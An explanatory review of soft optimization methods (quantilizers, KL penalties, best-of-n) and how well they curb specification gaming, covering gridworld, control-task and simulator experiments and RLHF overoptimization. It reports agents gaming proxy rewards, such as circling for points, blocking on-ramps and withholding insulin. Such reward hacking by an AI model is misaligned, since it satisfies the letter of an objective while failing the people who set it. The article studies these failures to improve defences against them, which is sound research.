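# Empirical tests of soft optimization against specification gaming

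## What is soft optimization, and what would count as a fair test of it?

Soft optimization, also called mild optimization, is a family of methods in artificial intelligence for pursuing a flawed objective only part of the way. A soft optimizer favours behaviour that scores well on the objective but stays close to behaviour that people already trust, such as the way humans did the same task in recorded examples. The methods are meant to address a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Designers rarely have a formula for what they want, called the true reward, so they write down or train a measurable score that usually goes along with it, called the proxy reward. In an experiment, the researcher can compute both, but the system learns only from the proxy.

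*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) gives the standard illustration of specification gaming. It describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game that most people play by trying to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect racing performance well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

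This behaviour is usually called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. The agent scores high on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward. "Reward hacking" means the same thing. Krakovna and colleagues trace the boat's circling to a shaping reward, a small extra reward given along the way that makes a task easier to learn but can also change which behaviour is best.

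A better proxy can only partly remedy specification gaming. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all policies (rules for choosing actions, including random ones), this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. A proxy will therefore normally leave some room for gaming. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) treat specifying the right objective as one research problem, and avoiding undesirable behaviour when the objective does not quite match the designers' intentions as another. Soft optimization is one approach to the second problem. It keeps the system close to a reference behaviour, called the base policy, whereas a maximizer pursues the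 proxy reward with no pull toward a base policy.

### Four soft optimizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. A q-quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward, takes them from the top until their combined probability reaches q, and samples from that set in the base policy's own proportions. If the base policy takes action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability D(a)/q when it lies above the cutoff and never when it lies below. The guarantee follows in one line:

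Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than under the base policy.

This is a density-ratio cap, and it is attractive because nobody has to know in advance which actions are harmful. Expected harm of any kind can be at most 1/q times what it is under the base policy. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the idea, puts the limit at 10 times the base policy's expected harm for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base policy, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches a maximizer confined to actions that the base policy sometimes takes.

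If hacks make up 1% of the base policy's outputs and score highest on the proxy reward, imitating the base policy produces hacks 1% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 10% of outputs, a tenth of which are hacks, so it hacks 10% of the time. A 0.01-quantilizer samples only from the top 1%, so it always hacks, like a maximizer. The cap on hacking therefore depends on how often the base policy hacks. A quantilizer never hacks if its base policy never does, but a small q can make occasional hacking frequent.

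The guarantee has other limits. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer that makes ten choices in a row can make one particular sequence of choices up to 10^10 times likelier than the base policy would. Quantilizers also do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. The base policy's average may be harmless there only because gains and losses cancel, and a quantilizer can keep the losses while discarding the gains. Carey (2019) formalizes this in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Quantilization gives the best available guarantee when the part of the true reward missing from the proxy has an upper limit, but when that part has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

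The KL-regularized policy is the version that language-model developers know best. It takes its name from KL divergence, a measure, in nats, of how far one probability distribution is from another. The designer subtracts this divergence from the reward, and the system maximizes the difference:

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ the base policy, r(x) the proxy reward of output x, and β a coefficient that sets how much reward must be on offer to justify moving away from π₀. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what happens without the KL penalty: the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, and would do so even if the reward were perfect. With the penalty, the best policy is the base policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

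π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out. Putting the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective peaks where π equals π\*. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, the formula is the same in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model trained on human comparisons, and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer. Only the source of r changes.

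A quantilizer's behavior depends only on how the proxy ranks outputs, but a KL-regularized policy's behavior also depends on the score margins. In the earlier case where 1% of the base policy's outputs are hacks, suppose all honest outputs score the same and all hacks score higher by the same margin. The policy then hacks about 9% of the time if the margin is 2.3 times β, half the time at 4.6 times β, and about 92% of the time at 7 times β. A fixed β therefore limits gaming only if the proxy does not overrate hacks by too much, and the designer usually does not know how much it overrates them.

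Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so it needs no training. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, but best-of-n comes close to a practical version. If 1% of the base policy's outputs are hacks and they score highest on the proxy, best-of-10 hacks just under 10% of the time, much like a 0.1-quantilizer.

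Some policies are anchored to human demonstrations. The simplest kind just copies what people did, which OpenAI suggested for the boat because nearly all human players try to finish the course. Others combine the proxy reward with a bonus for resembling the demonstrations. Carey is sceptical of these as a safeguard. A system that maximizes a weighted sum of reward and resemblance can still settle on one action, and when there are very many possible actions, the demonstrators may have had almost no chance of choosing that one. No density-ratio cap applies, so the loss has no upper limit. Quantilizing the demonstrations (ranking them by proxy reward and imitating the top fraction) avoids the problem, so a policy can be both anchored to demonstrations and a quantilizer.

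### What a fair test needs

It is tempting to train a maximizer and a soft optimizer, observe that the soft one has a lower average proxy reward, and conclude that it games less. A toy case in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) is enough to see why that fails. A base policy has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward, which partly counts a spurious feature, scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare third output is the hack. Quantilizers with different values of q then give these averages:

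| Setting | Proxy reward | True reward | Share of hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (imitation) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| q = 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 3% |
| q = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 4% |
| q = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 20% |
| q = 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 50% |
| q = 0.02 or less, and the maximizer | 0.64 | 0.40 | 100% |

As q increases from the maximizer to 0.5, the proxy reward falls by 0.02 while the true reward more than doubles. As q increases further, to imitation, both rewards fall. A lower proxy reward therefore doesn't show whether the true reward improved. Soft optimizers give up some proxy reward by design, and a half-trained system would also have a lower proxy reward.

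Equal proxy rewards don't show that two policies do the task equally well. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small grid in which a cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor registers the cell as clean either way. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that only covered dirt averaged a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while one that always carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6.

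A fair test needs a true reward that the experimenter can measure and the system never trains on. This is easy to arrange in simulators. For language models, the true reward usually comes from a gold reward model, a fixed model that stands in for the human judge, which raises doubts about how well it represents human judgment.

A fair test also needs four arms. One is imitation, the unchanged base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this baseline to define reward hacking, which occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. If a soft optimizer cannot beat imitation, the designer might as well have skipped the optimization. In Carey's three simulated tasks, the quantilizers always beat the maximizer but did somewhat worse than imitation in two.

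The obvious comparison is between a soft optimizer and a maximizer. The test is informative only if the maximizer games its specification, and it may not. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tracked the true reward in many small simulated environments as optimization of a proxy increased. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Where it does not fall, a soft optimizer has no such loss to prevent.

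The comparison that experimenters most often leave out is a maximizer stopped early. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models against a learned proxy and found that the gold reward rose at first and then fell, a decline they call overoptimization. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training sooner in their setup, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. A soft optimizer that beats only the fully trained maximizer may do so entirely because it moved less far from its starting point. Karwowski and colleagues treat early stopping as a method in its own right, which is a good reason to include it in the comparison.

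Each method with an adjustable strength should be tested at a range of settings. With a large enough β, any KL-regularized policy reverts to its base policy, so it games no more than the base policy does and is no more useful. A fair test therefore compares how much each method games at the same level of true task performance, meaning how much of the real job gets done. Matching methods by KL divergence from the base policy is a poor substitute, because different methods can change the policy in very different ways for the same divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues come close to a model design. They ran each kind of penalty over a range of coefficients and compared the results with the base policy, an unregularized maximizer and, in most environments, a policy trained on the true reward as a ceiling. However, their headline figures use the best coefficient for each method as judged by the true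 reward, which a designer outside the laboratory would not have, and their baselines include no maximizer stopped early.

They also ran five random seeds per setting, which matters because results can vary widely between seeds. In a traffic simulator, one form of KL penalty had a median true reward of −1.34 (in thousands), better than the base policy's −2.28, but the standard deviation across seeds was 22.6. At least one run must have gone very badly, so an experiment with a single seed could have shown either a success or a severe failure.

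Finally, a fair test has to count the gaming separately from the true reward. In the toy case above, the quantilizers with q = 0.7 and q = 0.1 have the same true reward of 0.80, but one hacks 3% of the time and the other 20%. That difference matters if hacks do more damage in use than the experimenter's true reward allows for. The count also depends on what the experimenter classes as gaming. Osei trained one agent on the proxy reward alone and another with a penalty for gaming plus honest demonstrations. Both ended with a proxy reward of 23. The first delivered no dirt and covered two cells, while the second delivered two units and covered none. If only covered cells count as gaming, the second agent did not game at all. But Osei also counts one unit of dirt that the second agent picked up and never delivered, which the sensor registered as a clean cell.

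## Did quantilizers beat maximizers in gridworlds and simple control tasks?

Quantilizers earned more true reward than maximizers in the two studies that tested them most directly, a gridworld experiment from 2017 and a set of simulated control tasks from 2019. It is less clear whether they improved on the behaviour they started from, because the gridworld study did not make that comparison, and in the control tasks quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only once.

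### A gridworld with one corrupt tile

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some places. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. They tested such agents in a gridworld, a board of 25 tiles on which the agent could move one tile in any of four directions or stay put at each step. One corrupt tile had a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had proxy and true rewards of 0.9, and each empty tile had 0.1 for both. The board never reset, so an agent could stay on one tile for the rest of the run.

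Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The maximizer was Q-learning, which estimates the long-run proxy reward of each move and takes the move with the highest estimate, though here it moved at random 10% of the time. Softmax Q-learning uses the same kind of estimates but chooses moves at random, with better moves more likely. The quantilizer wanders until it has visited every tile, lists the tiles whose proxy reward is at least a threshold δ, picks one uniformly at random, goes there and stays. The table gives the average proxy reward, then the average true reward. The last row is a calculation, explained below.

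| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 / 0.009 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |
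| Equal chance of each rewarding tile (calculated) | 0.95 / 0.45 | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.72 |

The proxy and true rewards differ by exactly 1 on the corrupt tile and are equal everywhere else, so the difference between their averages is the share of time an agent spent gaming. Q-learning spent about 90% of its time on the corrupt tile regardless of the number of goal tiles, and softmax spent 55% to 64%. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizers spent 15% to 44% of their time there. Their proxy rewards were almost the same as Q-learning's, so a designer who saw only the proxy could not have told the agents apart.

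The quantilizer's score is easy to predict. Any threshold above 0.1 and no higher than 0.9 admits the goal tiles and the corrupt tile and nothing else. With g goal tiles, the agent lands on a goal with probability g/(g + 1), so its average true reward should be:

0.9 · g/(g + 1)

The predicted average true reward is 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 for one, two and four goal tiles. Quantilizers with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 behave identically. With two or four goals, the differences between thresholds are roughly what chance would produce, although Everitt and colleagues remark that the best threshold varies with the number of goal tiles. Each run ends on one tile whose true reward is either 0.9 or 0, so an average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.04. Five of the six averages lie within two standard errors of the prediction, and the other (0.504) lies just outside.

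Chance can't explain the results with one goal tile. At δ = 0.2 the average of 0.378 is fairly close to 0.45, but at 0.5 and 0.8 it drops to 0.133 and 0.049. At δ = 0.8 the quantilizer spent 93% of its time on the corrupt tile, slightly more than Q-learning did. These results contradict the theory in the same paper, which predicts an average of at least 0.4 because at least half of the agent's choices should land on a tile with a true reward of 0.8 or more. The agent probably did not follow its definition. It may sometimes have chosen before finding the goal tile, leaving only the corrupt tile on its list. The proxy reward of 0.838 at δ = 0.2 is also odd, because an agent that stays on either rewarding tile averages at least 0.9. Everitt and colleagues report that extra goal tiles help the quantilizer a great deal, but do not explain why it did so much worse than predicted with one.

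The three thresholds also miss the settings where the outcome should change. At δ = 0.1 or below, every tile qualifies, so the agent settles on a random tile and averages a true reward of 0.13, 0.16 or 0.22, depending on the number of goals. Above 0.9, only the corrupt tile qualifies, and the true reward is zero. Raising δ from 0.90 to 0.91 would therefore take the agent from its best performance to constant gaming, while its proxy reward rose to 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of their own environment, warns that adjusting a quantilizer's parameter can seem to improve performance while adding risk, until a failure that may be sudden.

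Everitt and colleagues used no human behaviour, so their experiment had no imitation arm. The random-tile agent fills that role, because this quantilizer's base policy is a uniform choice of tile. One tile in 25 is corrupt, so the base policy hacks 4% of the time. With one goal tile, the quantilizer samples from the top two tiles, or 8% of the board, and should hack half the time. That is the most that the density-ratio cap allows (12.5 times 4%). A uniform choice of tile is trustworthy here only because good tiles are at least as common as corrupt ones on the board. *Embedded Agency* raises the general problem of where trusted distributions come from.

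Results also depend on what the agent randomizes over. Softmax selection has the same form as a KL-regularized policy with a uniformly random base policy, applied to one move at a time. Everitt and colleagues show how this can fail with an example in which one action leads to an honest state and all the others lead to a corrupt state that scores slightly higher. With 100 actions, softmax almost always ends up in the corrupt state, whatever the temperature. A quantilizer that samples states chooses each with equal probability, but one that sampled from the top 10% of actions would always end up in the corrupt state, because 99 of the 100 actions lead there and they score highest. The quantilizer's advantage therefore comes from sampling states rather than actions, and the designer has to know that states are the right thing to sample.

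Quantilizing is harder in tasks where the agent can't collect reward by standing still. Sampling from the highest-scoring policies does not help if they all lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a general quantilizer that picks policies drawing their reward from separate sets of states, and favours policies supported by many states. It has to estimate the value of every stationary policy (every fixed rule for acting in each state), and they call it unsuitable for practical use. They also speculate that in CoastRunners a quantilizer could choose among a large range of winning policies by giving up only about 20% of its score, but they did not test this.

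### Three control tasks with human demonstrations

Carey replaced the uniform base policy with recorded human play in three standard simulated tasks with altered rewards. In each task, a reinforcement learner can score well on the proxy by doing something the designer does not want.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Human demonstrations | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive a car out of a valley | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for each step until the finish | 901, played by the experimenter | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
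| Hopper: move a one-legged robot forward | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time upright plus distance covered | 3,835, played by Carey and a student volunteer | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball: an Atari game | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for time with the ball trapped between two bumpers | 380, from a public dataset of Atari play | Trapped the ball between the bumpers and kept it there |

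Carey built each quantilizer by behavioural cloning, training a neural network to predict what the human did at each moment in the top fraction q of the recorded attempts, ranked by proxy reward. The proxy reward was used only for this ranking, so the quantilizer could improve on the average human only by copying better humans. Imitation is the same procedure with q = 1. The maximizer was a different reinforcement learning algorithm in each task. Carey ran the quantilizers with five random seeds.

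In all three tasks the maximizer earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward, and the quantilizers earned more true reward. In Mountain Car, the maximizer failed despite being capable of the task. Carey chose its algorithm because it performed well when trained on the true reward, whereas a deep Q-learning agent got stuck even then. The results appear only in plots, with no numbers in the text, so they support a ranking of the methods better than an estimate of how much gaming fell.

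Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper did substantially better than imitation. Quantilizers with a larger q barely improved on imitation there, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball quantilizers did somewhat worse. The 0.01-quantilizer succeeded in Hopper because people who leaned forward more also tended to hop better. Within the range of human play, the proxy was a fair guide to the true reward, so copying the attempts with the most lean meant copying better attempts. The maximizer left that range and learned to fall forward, which produces a lot of lean.

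In Mountain Car, by contrast, the proxy reward rose as q shrank, but the true reward ended up lower than with imitation. This counts as mild reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. It can happen without any bizarre behaviour because the proxy scores the car's position at every step, so a human attempt that spent longer on the right-hand side can score higher than one that finished quickly.

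#### The guarantee, and the one task that met its condition

Carey's theory splits the true reward into the proxy reward and an omitted part, which is everything the designer cares about but left out of the proxy. It assumes that the demonstrators themselves do not do too badly on the omitted part, so that its average over their behaviour is at least −k. It also assumes that the omitted part has an upper limit c, which no action can exceed. A q-quantilizer then satisfies:

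E[true reward] ≥ E[proxy reward] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

This follows from each action's shortfall, the amount by which it falls below the upper limit c. The shortfall is never negative, and it averages at most k + c for the demonstrators. The density-ratio cap therefore limits the quantilizer's average shortfall to at most (k + c)/q. Subtracting that from c gives the last two terms.

Suppose the demonstrators lose 2 points on average through effects the proxy omits. If those effects can only be losses (c = 0), a 0.1-quantilizer loses at most 20 points through them. If some actions carry a hidden gain of up to 5 points, the maximum loss rises to 65, because gains can mask losses in the demonstrators' average. According to Carey, if the omitted effects have a lower limit but no upper one, either pure optimization or pure imitation has a better guarantee than any quantilizer between them.

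Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks that satisfies the condition. The omitted part of its reward is a penalty for using the bumper trick, which can lower the true reward but never raise it. In Mountain Car and Hopper, the omitted part has no limit in either direction, so only imitation has a guarantee. By the theory, quantilization should therefore do best in Video Pinball, but it did best in Hopper.

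Part of the reason is that the formula gives a lower limit on performance and doesn't promise an improvement over imitation. When c is zero, the quantilizer's guarantee exceeds the one for imitation only if the quantilizer raises the proxy reward by more than k(1/q − 1). With an average hidden loss of k = 2 points, that is 18 points at q = 0.1 and 198 points at q = 0.01. In Video Pinball, the proxy reward showed no clear trend as q fell, so the quantilizers gained little to offset the extra risk.

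The other part is the cloning, because the theorem describes a perfect quantilizer, while Carey points out that the trained one sees only a sample of human behaviour and copies it imperfectly. With 380 recorded games, the top 10% is 38 games and the top 1% is about four, which is little data for learning pinball from screen images. If a network trained on the best games does not score better than one trained on all of them, the experiment has hardly tested quantilization. The Video Pinball result is therefore weak evidence for or against the theory.

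Hopper departs from the theory in a different way. The players pushed each joint forward, pushed it back or left it alone, and the network learned how likely each choice was. When it controlled the robot, it applied the average of these choices instead of sampling one. If the players pushed a joint forward half the time and back half the time, the network would apply no force, which they might never have done in that situation. The density-ratio cap holds only for an agent that samples, so the most successful quantilizer in the study had no guarantee, even assuming the omitted part was limited.

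#### Discrepancies in the report of the experiment

The paper is inconsistent about which quantilizers it tested. Its methods section gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption of the results plot lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The caption is probably right, since the discussion of Hopper refers to q = 0.01 and the example command in the public code, *quantilizers*, uses the caption's values. The discrepancy matters because the only clear win over imitation came at q = 0.01, which the methods section omits. The count of Hopper demonstrations is also inconsistent, since Carey's 1,462 attempts and the volunteer's 2,273 add up to 3,735, not 3,835.

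The summaries are also more favourable than the results. According to *quantilizers*, the quantilizing agent gets more true reward than both imitation and reinforcement learning in all the environments. The paper's abstract likewise claims that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks. The results section supports this for reinforcement learning but not for imitation.

The experiments also don't compare quantilizers with a maximizer stopped early, or with any of the methods Carey distrusts, which maximize a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to demonstrations. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, imitation alone did better than the quantilizers, so it accounts for all of their lead over the reinforcement learners.

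### Tests since 2019

Few direct tests of quantilizers followed. Most later experiments in simulators used KL penalties instead, and best-of-n sampling became the practical substitute in language models. Karwowski and colleagues used gridworlds in 2023, including one with a cliff, but they studied early stopping as the remedy. LessWrong posts tagged quantilization, such as Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, are mostly theory.

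Some researchers have used the same mechanism to deal with a different kind of error. Carey notes that Mishra and colleagues rediscovered quantilization in 2017 as a way to plan inside a learned model of the world, with the model's predicted performance as the proxy reward. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) applies it to learning from a fixed set of recorded actions. The method estimates how likely each action is under the recorded behaviour and how much reward it brings. In each situation it draws 100 actions from the estimated behaviour, finds a chosen quantile of their estimated rewards, and imitates only the recorded actions whose estimated reward reaches that quantile.

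Its synthetic test is a one-step task in which any action outside the range of the recorded behaviour gets a reward of −1. An optimizer that relied on its own estimates outside that range could do badly, so the task rewards staying close to the data. But the recorded rewards are the true ones, so the only errors are in estimation, and more data would correct them. The test therefore cannot show whether the method reduces specification gaming, which comes from a flaw in the proxy that more data would not correct.

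Another approach uses no base policy. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a report on a two-month internship under Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, describes agents that try to reach a given expected total reward and no more. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a summary of the same project, links to an implementation in a standard reinforcement learning library. Preliminary results were promising in multi-armed bandits, tasks with a single repeated choice between options, but fell short in more complex settings. These agents are satisficers (they aim for good enough), not quantilizers, and no density-ratio cap limits how strangely they may reach the target.

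The most concrete plan for testing quantilizers in deep reinforcement learning came from AI Safety Camp, where volunteer teams work on research projects for a few months. Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023) planned to study variations of the quantilizer but ended up working on the foundations of soft optimization (*AISC team report*). Benjamin Kolb, a member of that team, then proposed a project called *Scalable Soft Optimization* for the camp's 2025 edition, which ran from January to April (*AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*).

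Kolb starts from the fact that a q-quantilizer is a base policy conditioned on success, meaning on a total proxy reward of at least some score β that the base policy reaches with probability q. A sharp cutoff is awkward for learning algorithms, so Kolb replaces it with a smooth one. In practice this means training with an existing method for KL-regularized policies, called soft Q-learning, on a capped reward:

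capped reward = log σ((r − β)/α)

Here r is the total proxy reward, σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets how sharp the cutoff is. The capped reward rises in step with r well below β and is nearly flat well above it, where extra proxy reward adds almost nothing. As α shrinks, the policy approaches a true quantilizer, and as β grows without limit, it becomes an ordinary KL-regularized policy.

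The cap addresses a weakness of KL-regularized policies when the proxy greatly overrates a hack. Suppose honest behaviour scores exactly β, a hack scores 10 points more, and α is 1. An ordinary KL-regularized policy with a coefficient of 1 multiplies the base policy's odds of the hack versus honest behaviour by about 22,000. With the cap, the factor is about 2, so a hack that was rare under the base policy would stay rare.

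The cap applies to the total reward, and the capped total can't be split into separate rewards for each step, so the agent has to track what it has already earned. Randomness in the environment is harder to handle. Some high totals come from luck, and a policy that copies the actions behind them may take bad risks as if the luck were sure to repeat. Soft Q-learning already adjusts for this, but Kolb expects the capped version to need more adjustment.

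Kolb proposed adding reward hacks to classic reinforcement learning tasks and comparing the capped agents with the uncapped baseline. Kolb's alternative was to train small language models against a reward model, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward. The proposal contains no results. As of June 2026, Kolb's author page on LessWrong listed the 2023 report by Fischer and colleagues but no write-up of the later project.

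## Do KL penalties reduce gaming in simulated environments where the true reward is known?

KL penalties can prevent the worst gaming in simulators, but they rarely improve much on the base policy. In the most thorough comparison, by Laidlaw and colleagues, an unpenalized maximizer did far worse than the base policy in all four simulators. A KL penalty on the policy's actions prevented this every time, but it clearly beat the base policy in only one simulator, beat it slightly in another and roughly matched it in the other two. Even these results depend on a coefficient that the researchers chose using the true reward.

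### Four simulators and their hacks

The simplest of the four environments is a small grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which a robot waters tomatoes. The other three come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which added flawed rewards to existing simulators of road traffic, an epidemic and diabetes. The table describes the versions that Laidlaw and colleagues used.

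| Simulator | Proxy reward | True reward | What gaming looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato garden | Tomatoes that appear watered | Tomatoes that are watered | The robot stands in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered |
| Traffic | Average speed of all cars | Short average commute | A controlled car stops on the on-ramp for good, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind it wait |
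| Pandemic | Few infections and light restrictions | The same, plus low political cost | The policy imposes strict distancing before the public can see signs of infection |
| Glucose | Mainly the cost of insulin | The patient's health risk | The patient gets too little insulin, and glucose leaves the healthy range |

In the traffic environment, the policy controls a few cars among many that follow a standard model of human driving. The pandemic policy raises, lowers or keeps the current restriction level each day, with five levels available, and it receives test results but not the true number of infections. The glucose policy sets an insulin dose every five minutes.

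Whether a policy counts as gaming depends on which reward the experimenter calls true. Pan and colleagues set up the glucose task the other way round, with health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits, as the true reward. Their larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the safer treatment cost more overall, so it counted as misaligned. A policy that spends more on insulin to keep a patient healthy could count as gaming in one study and as success in the other.

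### Gaming grows with capability

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies across these three simulators and the Atari game Riverraid, then varied the learner's capability, mostly by changing the size of its neural network by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. The true reward fell as capability increased in five of the nine cases. In four of those it fell suddenly, which they call a phase transition. In traffic, small networks learned to merge onto the highway by slightly slowing the other cars, but networks beyond a certain size learned to stop on the ramp. A designer could not have predicted this change from the results for smaller networks.

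Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When the controlled cars could set their acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. When more testing in the simulated population gave the pandemic policy better information, its true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, longer training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it.

Because of these sudden changes, a KL coefficient that is strong enough for a small network may be too weak for a larger one. Neither study tested this, since Pan and colleagues used no KL penalty and Laidlaw and colleagues trained only one size of policy network in each simulator.

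Pan and colleagues tested an assumption behind the penalty, that gaming takes a policy further from trusted behaviour than honest improvement does. They measured how far other policies' actions were from a trusted policy's, and checked whether this distance separated gaming policies from acceptable ones. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, averaged over a run. A gaming policy had the larger distance 89% of the time in a traffic bottleneck, but only 53% when average speed replaced commute time in the reward, and 45% in the pandemic simulation. Chance would give 50%. Each test set had only 10 to 23 policies, so the percentages are rough.

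A different statistic, the range of the distance over a run (largest minus smallest), did better in the two hard cases. It identified the gaming policy 71% of the time for average speed and 88% of the time in the pandemic, using a related measure called the Hellinger distance. Averaging can apparently hide a few decisive departures from the trusted policy, and an ordinary KL penalty on actions is an average.

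### Penalties on actions and on visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues made most of their base policies much as a designer might. For traffic, they trained a network to copy the standard model of human driving. For glucose, they copied a conventional controller that the simulator's designers had tuned, and for the pandemic, they copied a mix of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used. The exception was the tomato robot, which they trained on the true reward and then made act at random 10% of the time to leave room for improvement.

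In the three realistic simulators, every new policy started as a copy of the base policy and then trained on the proxy reward. One arm had no penalty. A second had a KL penalty on actions, which compares the two policies' choices in each state the new policy visits. Developers use this penalty for language models. A third had a KL penalty on visited states, which compares how often each policy ends up in each state. Nobody can compute that directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it with a network trained to tell the two policies' states apart. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds at each method's best coefficient, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

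| Arm | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL penalty on visited states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In the traffic simulation, the penalty on actions closed about 70% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. It closed less than 1% of the gap in the pandemic simulation. In the glucose simulation, the policy trained with the penalty did slightly worse than the base policy, though the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds.

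The gain in the tomato environment is also smaller than it looks. At the largest coefficient, 16, the penalty should reproduce the base policy, but the true reward was 6.13, compared with 5.86 for the base policy. More than half of the apparent gain over the base policy therefore appeared even when the proxy reward had almost no influence.

The penalty on visited states did better than the penalty on actions in three of the four simulators. The action penalty's weaker results were not due to the choice of KL. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a chi-squared penalty, which much more heavily penalizes behaviour that the base policy almost never shows. Applied to actions, it did no better than KL in the pandemic (−12.29) or glucose (−74.8) simulators.

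### How a small change in actions leads to different states

In a hypothetical example, a robot works for 100 steps in a room with a one-way door. Beyond the door, the proxy reward is high and the true reward is low. At each step in the room, the base policy has a 0.1% chance of going through the door, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The two policies behave identically once they are through.

At each step, the new policy and the base policy choose actions with almost the same probabilities. The KL divergence between their action distributions is about 0.04 nats in the room and zero beyond it, where the new policy collects its reward without further penalty. The average over the whole run is about 0.018 nats per step. But the new policy goes through the door in 87% of runs, compared with 10% for the base policy, and spends 57% of its steps on the wrong side, compared with 5%. The KL divergence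 between their distributions of visited states is about 1.06 nats, or 60 times the average for actions, so a penalty on visited states with the same coefficient would be about 60 times as large for the new policy.

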